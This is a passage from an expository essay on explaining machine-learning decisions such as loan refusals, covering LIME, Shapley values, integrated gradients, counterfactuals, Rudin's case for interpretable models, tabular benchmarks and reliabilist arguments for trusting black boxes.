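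The size of the neighbourhood, which σ controls, can even reverse an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, fitted straight lines to a single curve around the same point and got opposite slopes from different ranges. The same could happen to a loan applicant. Suppose she has three credit cards, and with the rest of her file unchanged the model would give these estimates:

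| Credit cards | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of repaying | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

A line through the estimates for two, three and four cards falls by 0.04 per card, while a line fitted to all five estimates rises by about 0.05 per card. The first is a better guide to the effect of one more card and the second to the overall trend, but a notice that listed only "number of credit cards" would hide the difference. LIME can at least measure how well its line fits the sampled outputs, so a lender could report a poor fit or withhold the explanation.

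### Shapley values: sharing out the difference

Another approach gives each fact in the applicant's file a share of the gap between her estimate and the average estimate, so that the shares add up to the whole gap. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint enterprise among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applied this rule to models under the name SHAP, treating the facts as the members and the model's output as the proceeds.

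Suppose the applicant earns $30,000 and owes $12,000, and the model uses only those two facts. The expected estimate is 0.70, the average, when nothing is known about her, 0.60 when only her income is known, 0.65 when only her debt is known, and 0.40 when both are known. The apparent effect of income depends on whether it is added before or after debt, so the method averages that effect over every order.

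| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10 | 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.40 − 0.65 = −0.25 | 0.65 − 0.70 = −0.05 |
| Average | −0.175 | −0.125 |

The two averages add up to −0.30, which is the whole fall from 0.70 to 0.40. On its own, her low income would lower the estimate by 0.10, and her large debt would lower it by 0.05. The other 0.15 comes from having both together, and the method splits it equally between them.

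For n facts, the share of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other facts, |S| is the number of facts in S, and v(S) is the expected estimate when only those facts are known. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i. With 30 facts there are more than a billion sets, so software usually tries a sample. Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values if it uses one particular weighting, which favours copies that keep nearly all of the facts or almost none.

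They defended the rule by proving that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions, among methods that give each fact a share and add the shares up:

- Local accuracy: the shares add up to the difference between the estimate and the average.
- Missingness: a fact that is absent from the case gets no share.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a fact contributes at least as much as before, whatever else is known, its share does not fall.

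The uniqueness proof takes v as given, so somebody still has to decide what the model is expected to output when a fact is unknown. That choice weakens the result's appeal for a refusal notice, which is that it seems to leave the lender no room to pick a convenient answer. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, listed several definitions in use and concluded that the differences between them made the uniqueness result "meaningless".

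### Correlated facts and comparison groups

The disagreement is mostly about how to handle correlated facts. The observational version averages the model's output over people who share the known facts. If all that is known about an applicant is her low income, it averages over low earners, with the debts they tend to have. The interventional version keeps her income but combines it with debts drawn from all applicants, which breaks the link between income and debt.

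Suppose another model uses income and ignores postcode. The average estimate is 0.70, people with the applicant's income get 0.60, and people in her postcode, who tend to be poorer than average, get 0.64 on average. The interventional version assigns −0.10 to income and nothing to postcode. In the observational version, postcode gets −0.06 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, so its share is −0.03 and income's is −0.07. An applicant given the observational version would read that her postcode counted against her, although the model never used it.

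Sundararajan and Najmi regard it as a defect that the observational version can give shares to facts a model doesn't use, because an auditor might wrongly accuse the model of using a forbidden fact. On records of 442 diabetes patients, they trained a linear model that used only three of ten available facts, and the observational version gave shares to the other seven as well. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think this can be an advantage. If a lender removes race from a model but keeps facts that stand in for it, observational values may reveal the connection.

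Chen and colleagues argue that the right version depends on the purpose. They trained a logistic regression on loans from the LendingClub website, ranked each applicant's facts by both versions, and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with the average value. The predicted odds of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because in a linear formula the interventional share is the weight multiplied by the fact's distance from the average, which is exactly how much the output changes when the average replaces the fact.

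In their other, more informative experiment, they took real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking found more of the 40. A biologist wants to know which genes matter in the patient, but the model may have picked only one gene from a group whose activity rises and falls together.

For a refused applicant, the interventional version looks better, since American law requires the explanation to give the factors actually responsible for the refusal. But mixing facts from different people can create impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history, and the model's outputs for these may be arbitrary. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers another version, which requires the user to specify which facts cause which. It agrees with the interventional version if something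 else causes both facts, and with the observational version if each influences the other. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between versions a source of controversy.

The observational version also needs a rule for who counts as similar. If no past applicant had exactly the woman's income or exactly her debt, she is the only match on either fact, and the estimate drops to 0.40 as soon as one of them is known. Each fact then gets −0.15, as it would in any model that gave her 0.40. Grouping nearby incomes together avoids this, but the width of the groups affects the shares.

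The user must also choose a comparison group. According to *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), interventional shares are the average of the shares obtained by comparing the case with each member of the group. Suppose the lender compares the applicant only with someone who barely passed, with an income of $32,000, debts of $9,000 and an estimate of 0.50. The model would give an estimate of 0.48 for her income combined with the other person's debts, and 0.43 for her debts combined with the other person's income. The shares are now −0.025 for income and −0.075 for debt. Her debt is therefore the main reason in this comparison, whereas her income was the main reason when she was compared with the average applicant. The official commentary on Regulation B allows a similar choice for scorecards, so SHAP would not remove that discretion.

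### Integrated gradients: following a path from a baseline

Neural networks allow a quicker method because a computer can easily calculate their gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. However, the gradient at the case being explained can be misleading. If a model's estimate rises with income up to $60,000 and then levels off, the gradient for income is zero for someone who earns $100,000, even though income raised that person's estimate.

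Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed adding up gradients on the way to the case. The user picks a baseline x′, such as an all-black picture, and the method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input x. The share of input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

where F is the network and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice a program adds up the gradients at 20 to 300 points, which usually brings the total within 5% of the right answer. The user can check this, because the exact shares must add up to the difference between the output for the case and the output for the baseline.

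The method helped find a flaw in a network that predicted whether molecules would act on a particular protein. Several atoms in one molecule received identical shares although they were bonded to different atoms. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the network's design, which did not properly combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

The choice of baseline matters because the formula multiplies by each input's distance from it. With a black baseline, the black pixels in a photograph of a black cat are assigned no importance, however much they helped the network recognise the cat. For a loan, an average applicant would be a more natural baseline than one with no income and no debt, which would describe hardly any real applicant. The method also needs access to the gradients, which outsiders usually lack, and does not work on random forests, whose outputs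 change in jumps.

Even with the same baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide credit differently. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0), and the case being explained is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the first number all the credit because it is always the smaller one on the straight line from the baseline to the case. Shapley values give each number half because raising either one alone would leave the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective".

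Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) claimed that integrated gradients was the only path method that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved new ones from four different sets of conditions. Integrated gradients and a rival method that gives different answers therefore both have sound proofs in their favour. The proofs establish what each method guarantees, but people still have to decide which guarantees matter.

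### Counterfactuals: finding a nearby case with a different outcome

An applicant who wants a loan may not care how the lender divides up the 0.30. Wachter and colleagues proposed telling her about a similar file that would have succeeded. Their procedure leaves the model's weights alone and searches for an altered file x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output, here 0.50, and d measures the distance from her real file x. The program raises λ, which penalises missing the target, until the output is close enough to y′. Starting from different random files can produce several answers.

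Suppose the search finds this counterfactual: "If you had owed $8,000 instead of $12,000, your estimate would have been 0.50 and we would have approved the loan." SHAP compared her with the average applicant and gave her income the larger share, but the counterfactual mentions only her debt. Both can be correct, because SHAP accounts for the 0.30 between her estimate and the average, and the counterfactual accounts for only the 0.10 between her estimate and the threshold. She cannot work out the counterfactual from the shares. Her income's share was −0.175, for example, but if only her debt were known, the expected estimate would be 0.65, which is 0.25 higher than her own.

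The counterfactual she receives depends on how distance is defined. Suppose an income of $36,000 would also have raised her estimate to 0.50. In dollars, the $4,000 change in debt is smaller than the $6,000 change in income. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each change by the typical spread of that fact, measured as the median distance from the median. If this is $5,000 for debts and $12,000 for incomes, the changes become 0.8 and 0.5, and the higher income becomes the nearest counterfactual.

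They demonstrated the problem on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance-exam score and race. For one student with an above-average prediction, they asked what would have made it average. With an unscaled distance, the search changed the exam score only from 48.0 to 45.9 but lowered the grade average from 3.7 to −1.6, which is impossible. With the recommended distance, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score fell to 32.4.

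For the Black students in the example, the search also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students did not change race, although they came from the same network. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged therefore does not show that a model's predictions are independent of race.

The same limitation affects an applicant looking for mistakes. A counterfactual can direct her to a wrong figure so that she doesn't have to check the whole file. But if the file wrongly lists somebody else's default, and the smallest change that would get her approved is a change in her debt, she may never learn about the default. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals for this kind of reason.

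Somebody also has to rule out useless answers, such as advice to become younger. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool that lets the user set conditions before it searches, for instance that age must not fall. It can also answer when part of the file is unspecified. Because the tool reasons about decision trees, explaining a neural network first requires a tree that closely imitates it, and the answers are only as good as that imitation.

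A counterfactual describes how the model's output would differ if certain inputs changed, but making those changes in life may have other effects. The applicant might raise her income by changing jobs, but her short time in the new job might count against her. The lender might also replace the model before she applies again. Wachter and colleagues suggest that lenders could address this by contractually promising to approve the loan if she meets the stated condition within a fixed period.

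## The view that important decisions need models people can read

When a lender uses a neural network and explains its decisions afterward, either the network or the explanation can be wrong. The lender could avoid wrong explanations by scoring applicants with a formula they can read. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that lenders, courts and hospitals should use readable models wherever they can. Her argument is partly about logic and partly about how accurate readable models are, and most of the later dispute is about accuracy.

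Her logical argument is that a completely faithful explanation would make the black box unnecessary, and any other explanation must sometimes be wrong. If a simple model used as an explanation agrees with the black box on 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in. An explanation of a single estimate may be more accurate, but there is no guarantee of this in advance, whereas with an interpretable model the explanation is the calculation itself.

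Rudin also has practical complaints. COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is based on more than 130 inputs but leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. A judge who could read the formula would know to allow for the charge separately, but Rudin thinks many judges may not realise that it is missing. Long questionnaires also make typing errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of answers at random, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% of forms with three answers.

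Cynthia Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The stronger rule is difficult to enforce against a company that claims to have looked for such a model and found none, because someone would have to build one to prove the company wrong. The weaker rule would at least make the company look for one. The effect of either rule depends on how often interpretable models match black boxes, and on how close their performance must be to count as a match.

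### Trees, scores and curves

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives an answer at the end of each branch, called a leaf. Older algorithms pick the best first question, then the best next one, and later cut back branches that don't help. Because they never reconsider an early choice, they may end up with 200 conditions where five would do as well. Newer programs look for the tree that minimises

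(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves)

where λ is the price of a leaf. Suppose λ is 0.01 and the lender has 1,000 past loans. A tree with four leaves that misclassifies 180 loans scores 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22. A tree with ten leaves that misclassifies 150 scores 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25, so the program prefers the smaller one. There are far too many possible trees to try them all, but mathematical results let a program discard huge groups of them at once. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, reports that the search now takes seconds or minutes even on large data sets.

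A point score is simpler still, because a person can add it up on paper. Physicians have developed hundreds of them, often by hand. An algorithm called RiskSLIM uses past cases to choose the points, which must be whole numbers from −10 to 10, and penalizes possible scores for each fact they use. Suppose a lender applied the score below to a woman who earns $30,000, owes $12,000, has just changed jobs, and has somebody else's default on her record.

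| Fact | Points | Her points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting points | +2 | +2 |
| Income under $35,000 | −1 | −1 |
| Debts over $10,000 | −1 | −1 |
| Default on record | −2 | −2 |
| Same job for two years or more | +1 | 0 |
| Total | | −2 |

If s is the total, the estimated chance of repaying is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Her total of −2 gives 0.12, and the lender approves anyone who reaches 0.50, which requires a total of 0. She can see that the default took two points off her total, that she would have got the loan without it, and that paying off some of her debt would not have been enough. The score sheet lists the default on its own line, whereas a counterfactual explanation might have left it out. The disadvantage is that the score sheet is crude, since it subtracts a point for a debt of $10,001 but nothing for a debt of $10,000.

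Generalized additive models avoid these jumps by replacing each fact's points with a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

In logistic regression every f is a straight line, but here it can curve. Rudin gives the example of age in predicting reoffending, where the risk should fall as people get older and then level off. To follow an estimate, a reader finds the person's value on each printed curve and adds up the results. If a model's estimates rose and fell as the number of credit cards increased, as in the LIME example, its curve would show this, but a single weight would not.

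A widely used version, the explainable boosting machine, can also include terms for pairs of facts, such as age and smoking. Each pair needs a grid of values instead of a curve. A model with dozens of facts and several pairs is much harder to understand as a whole than a five-line score, even if a reader can check every piece.

### What a reader can find

The standard example is the pneumonia model Lipton described, which treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported it in 2015, had fitted an additive model to hospital records, so asthma had its own term, which a doctor could read and someone could correct by hand. A neural network could have learned the same pattern, and testing it on more of those records would not have exposed the problem, because they contained the pattern too.

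But editing a term may not remove everything that is wrong. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained models on an American health survey to identify people who had had a heart attack. At one screening threshold, their additive model detected 89.0% of the men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of the women's. Its printed terms showed that sex affected the estimates partly in combination with age, general health and smoking. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five runs. Deleting every term that involved sex left a gap of 4.3 points, because other facts acted as stand-ins for sex. Also adjusting the starting value for each sex reduced the gap to 1.0 point.

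Giving women and men separate thresholds worked about as well. It also worked on a black box, where it reduced the gap from 12.7 points to 1.1. The readable form helped people see where the disparity came from, but they could have repaired the disparity without it.

For criminal justice, Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida:

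- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. This is good evidence that courts gain little accuracy from a secret formula with 130 inputs. It is weaker evidence about complex models, because experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin notes that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. For complex models, she relies on other studies, which found that standard machine-learning methods and readable models predicted reoffending about equally well.

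The list also shows that people can have a complete explanation of a prediction and still have to argue about whether it justifies a decision. It predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will be arrested, but that a 19-year-old woman with no record will not. Anyone can see that the reason is his sex, and many people would deny that his sex could justify keeping him in jail.

### Why simple models might be good enough

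When Hoadley told Breiman that his readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network, Breiman replied that it was an exception. Rudin thinks it is the norm for a large class of problems, and her argument uses an idea that Breiman himself named after *Rashomon*, the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the set of different models that fit the same data about equally well. For a class of models F, it contains every f in F that satisfies

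L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

where L measures error, f* is the best model in the class, and ε is how much extra error one is willing to tolerate. Hoadley had come across such a set. His models used anywhere from 27 to 36 facts about each borrower, and all of them performed equally well on the test data.

These sets tend to be large when outcomes are noisy. Whether people repay a loan depends partly on later events, such as illness or job loss, that no application can record. If 60 of 100 borrowers with identical files repaid, any model that answers yes or no will be wrong about at least 40 of them, however complex it is.

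*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains how noise favours simple models. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from one sample to the next. Very flexible models then fit chance patterns in the training data and do badly on new cases, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler ones. A larger fraction of the models in that smaller class are nearly as good as the best, so an even simpler model is likely to closely approximate at least one of them.

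The last step works only if simple models can approximate the complex ones well, and even then a good readable model is likely but not guaranteed. The argument also doesn't help in choosing between equally accurate models that disagree about a particular applicant.

Photographs differ from noisy data because a picture of a chair is always a picture of a chair, and a complex model can keep improving by using more detail. Rudin wrote in 2025 that neural networks dominated tasks like these but had made no progress on many noisy problems, "because they can't".

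### Testing the claim on tables

In 2018 FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted credit defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won one of the prizes. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well as black boxes on the competition's data.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, offer a broader test that was not designed to support either side. They examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept the 51 they judged to be realistic prediction tasks. The table gives results for four of these, with each type of model at its best setting. The measure is AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

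| Data set | Linear formula | Additive model | Best black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Is This a Good Customer | 0.738 | 0.751 | 0.748 |
| Bank customers who leave | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.874 |
| Amazon employees' access to resources | 0.851 | 0.842 | 0.883 |

On the first credit data set, the best black box ranks only two more pairs of borrowers correctly per thousand than the additive model, and 26 more than the linear formula. This supports Rudin's view that Breiman saw a large trade-off because the simple models he had in mind were linear formulas and early decision trees. But on the Amazon data, the additive model ranks 41 fewer pairs per thousand correctly than the best black box, and it does worse than the linear formula.

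Rudin's proposed rule would therefore need a margin. Bin Tareaf and colleagues set theirs at 0.005 before comparing models. With that margin, the rule would forbid a black box for either credit data set but permit one for predicting which customers will leave a bank, which is not a high-stakes decision about those customers. A large lender might object that even a difference of 0.002 is worth money.

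Their own results were even closer. On 442,067 survey respondents, logistic regression scored 0.8405, the additive model 0.8430 and the best black box 0.8440. The choice of inputs made a much larger difference than the choice of model. Earlier studies had included a past diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which may be consequences of a heart attack rather than warnings of one. Including these two inputs raised every model's score by about 0.05.

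Rudin had a similar experience when she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, but interpreting the results and correcting the data brought significant improvements. She concludes that readability can increase accuracy, an effect that benchmarks on fixed data sets cannot measure. The heart-attack study only partly supports this, because the researchers decided which inputs to remove before they fitted any model.

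Black boxes have recently gained a large lead over additive models across tables of all kinds. TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system from chess in which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten comparisons for every one lost. In 2025 the best additive entry had 1,292 points and the best method 1,569, which implies odds of about 5 to 1. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard of 31 October 2026, on which the figures were 1,254 and 1,957, or about 57 to 1. The leader, Kumo-Tabular, is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained beforehand on many other tables. It takes the labelled rows of a new table as input and makes predictions without further training.

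Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so it exaggerates small but consistent differences. TabArena also compares each method's error with that of the best method on each data set. On the October leaderboard, the best method's error was on average 20.6% lower than the additive model's, which is too much to dismiss. The same calculation on the 2025 figures gives about 1.5% for Give Me Some Credit and 26% for the Amazon data, so the average is little help in judging any particular decision.

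It is no longer safe to say that neural networks bring little improvement on tabular data in general. Rudin may still be right about noisy data, but the heart-attack study used older foundation models that rank well below the current leaders, so the comparison would need to be repeated with newer models.

Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes an earlier system, GAMformer, in which a foundation model reads a table and produces the curves of an additive model. A lender could then score applicants from the curves alone. People would not know how the network arrived at the curves, but they could read everything that affected an applicant's score.

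The choice of readable model matters too. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods, but no black boxes, on 216 data sets. In predicting a quantity, explainable boosting machines and programs that search for a short equation clearly beat linear formulas. In choosing between two categories, boosting machines had a slight lead and most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. Methods that search for the sparsest model took significantly longer to train, but this matters little to a lender that trains a model once and uses it on thousands of people.

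### Images and language

All these models need inputs that mean something to a reader. A single pixel doesn't, unlike a person's income, so a short decision tree over pixels would not help a reader. Rudin suggests copying experts, who explain a picture by pointing to parts of it. Her collaborators built a network that identifies a sparrow by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head and throat, with typical parts from its training pictures, and then adding up weighted similarity scores. The comparisons are steps in the calculation, and the network was about as accurate as the black boxes it was based on. A reader still has to trust the network's score for how similar two heads are, because an ordinary neural network produces the features it compares.

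Rudin, writing with Moshkovitz and colleagues in 2026, accepted that large language models have no known designs that make them interpretable, and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available. Her proposed rule applies only where an equally good readable model exists, so it would not forbid a language model where there is none. It could still apply if an agency used a language model for a decision that a short score could make from the same facts.

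Researchers are now working on such designs. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) surveys several approaches, including dividing a model into separate modules and tying its internal quantities to concepts that people recognise. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) measured the loss in performance from one design, which passes information through a fixed list of concepts and adds up their contributions. The loss was small and stayed constant over a thousandfold range of computing power.

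That is encouraging about the tradeoffs, but the concepts were mostly topics of passages in the training data. A claimant who was refused a benefit and learned that the topic of housing contributed heavily to the decision would still not know which condition she had failed to meet. Larger and more specific lists of concepts might help, though she would also need to know why the model applied a concept to her.

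Leonelli's alternative, in which a language model only supplies values to a readable network of probabilities, includes a safeguard against misread documents. If the values are inconsistent with one another, the network sends a specific question back to the language model. This might catch a file that lists someone as both unemployed and working full time, but not a wrong income that is consistent with the rest of the file.

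## The view that tested reliability is enough

A lender that cannot find a good enough readable model may still defend its black box by citing the model's record. If about four in ten past borrowers with estimates near 0.40 repaid, the lender may argue that this is enough reason to believe the refused applicant's estimate, however the model produced it. Philosophers who take this position deny that people must understand how a model works before they trust it. They disagree about what counts as good evidence of reliability, which is the main difficulty for the position.

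### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and it is still unclear why lithium steadies mood. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, use paracetamol as their example. They argue that people trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions behind them, including regulators they believe care about patients' safety. Hardly anyone's trust depends on knowing how the drug works. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes this as an argument from consistency, which holds that if medicine accepts treatments on evidence that they work, it should accept models on the same kind of evidence.

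Plausible explanations have also done harm in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would leave less cancer to return, until trials showed this was wrong. Researchers had reasons to expect beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped one large trial early because the disease was more common among participants taking beta-carotene with a form of vitamin A.

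Models need more than a good test score to meet the standard for medicines, though. In a drug trial, some patients get the drug and others don't, so the trial measures what happens when doctors use it. A test on held-back cases measures only how well a model's predictions match outcomes. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk could pass that test and still do badly in a trial where hospitals used it to decide whom to admit. To meet the standard, somebody has to compare decisions made with the model against decisions made without it, for one stated purpose.

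The philosopher Maya Krishnan defended a related view in 2020. According to Pedeferri's summary in *Against Interpretability* (2021), she argues that people want interpretability as a means to ends such as fairness and trustworthiness, which they may be able to achieve in other ways. She also thinks the term is unclear, and she compares tracing the path through a neural network to answering a question about someone's reasons by describing which neurons fired. She does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

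Methods other than explanation work well for some aims. A lender can check whether its model underestimates how likely women are to repay if it compares the model's estimates with the actual repayment rates of women and men, and an explanation of one woman's estimate would not settle that question. But this kind of audit misses isolated mistakes in one person's file.

Some philosophers therefore require more than reliability. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that people can contest decisions better if an algorithm helps them understand why its decision is correct. Babic and colleagues would trust a model nobody understands if it is reliable and there is an acceptable ethical justification for how its use distributes benefits and harms. They imagine a simple, readable formula for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it lowers a patient's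 chances of getting an organ if they drive a red sports car. Anyone who read the formula would trust it less, so understanding is not enough for trust.

The example also creates a problem for their own view. If the same rule were hidden in a black box, and few patients drove red sports cars, the overall allocation would look almost perfectly fair. Nobody would find the rule unless they suspected it and tested for it.

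### What makes a process reliable

The most developed version of the view is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek (2018) proposed for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. A simulation may involve more steps than anyone could check, so scientists could hardly believe any simulation if they had to check every step first. Durán and Formanek take their answer from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. He compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If that machine makes a good cup, the next will probably be good too, whereas an unreliable machine may have made a good cup by luck.

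On this view, people are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time. Reliability here means giving correct results, so a system that gives the same wrong answer every time is not reliable, even though its results are repeatable.

Goldman's theory doesn't require anyone to show that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do want researchers to have reasons for thinking so, and they list four sources:

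- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build models that differ in structure and see whether they agree. Two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, one built from individuals and one from whole populations, agreed closely on when infections would peak. They differed by 5 to 10% on how many people would fall ill.
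- A history of successes and failures with the techniques involved.
- Expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic.

Some of this applies less well to machine learning. Verification checks a program against equations, but nobody specified in advance how a learned credit model's estimates should depend on income. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they learned from the same records, because they may share a mistake.

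Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply computational reliabilism to medicine. They object to post-hoc explanations because the programs that produce them are also opaque, so a doctor who relies on one has to trust another black box. They also call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency.

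They claim less for reliability than some defenders of black boxes do. In their view, it justifies a doctor in believing a result but not yet in acting on it. Suppose a reliable model warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the warning and are putting safety first. Similarly, the estimate of 0.40 for the applicant could be correct, and the lender would still have to decide whether to refuse her.

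The theory also has to deal with models that score well on tasks that make no sense. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It achieved an AUC of 0.954 on about 1,850 identity photographs. To check that the network wasn't just fitting noise, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%.

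Durán nevertheless denies that the network is reliable. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network is not connected to what researchers know about either. He now divides the indicators of reliability into technical performance, connection with scientific knowledge and practice, and acceptance by communities that debate and replicate the results.

This gives the right result for the face classifier, but it makes the theory depend more on explanation than it first appeared to. To judge whether a model's outputs have any respectable scientific basis, people often need to know something about what the model uses. Wu and Zhang's project looked suspect from its description alone, but the description of a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays would not raise the same suspicion. Durán also doesn't say how to weigh the indicators when they conflict, so a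 company might emphasise the ones that favour its product.

### Whether people meet the standard

Nobody can directly observe a loan officer's reasoning, so it may seem unfair to demand more transparency from a model. Durán and Jongsma cite an argument of this kind by Zerilli and colleagues (2019), who reject the common assumptions that AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions.

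Psychologists have found good evidence against the second assumption. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which they asked shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer would.

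Later experiments on "choice blindness" asked people to explain choices they had not made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had picked and asked for their reasons, but in a few trials used sleight of hand to swap it for the rejected one. Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. Many gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected, and some praised features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had.

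These experiments show that a sincere and fluent explanation can be false, but not how often a loan officer's explanation is false, because the choices were quick, unimportant and mostly a matter of taste. A loan officer works from a file and written criteria, and a colleague can check whether an applicant refused for "too much debt" really exceeds the limit. The debt may justify the refusal even if it didn't cause the officer's decision. The experiments therefore give a much stronger reason not to demand a true causal account from people than not to demand reasons that others can check.

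Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh answered the double-standard argument by defending a higher standard of transparency for algorithms than for people in some situations, and they discussed automated transport in particular. There are good grounds for treating the two differently. A biased loan officer affects the applicants that officer handles, but a lender may apply one model to every applicant in the country. Engineers can also run a model on thousands of altered loan files and change it if they find a fault, which nobody can do with an officer. People have long experience of how other people go wrong, from tiredness to favouritism, whereas a model may fail in ways that no one thought to look for.

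### The X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) examined a failure of this kind in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

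A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on held-back images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The 0.931 figure was misleading even for Mount Sinai and the NIH, because the network's AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone.

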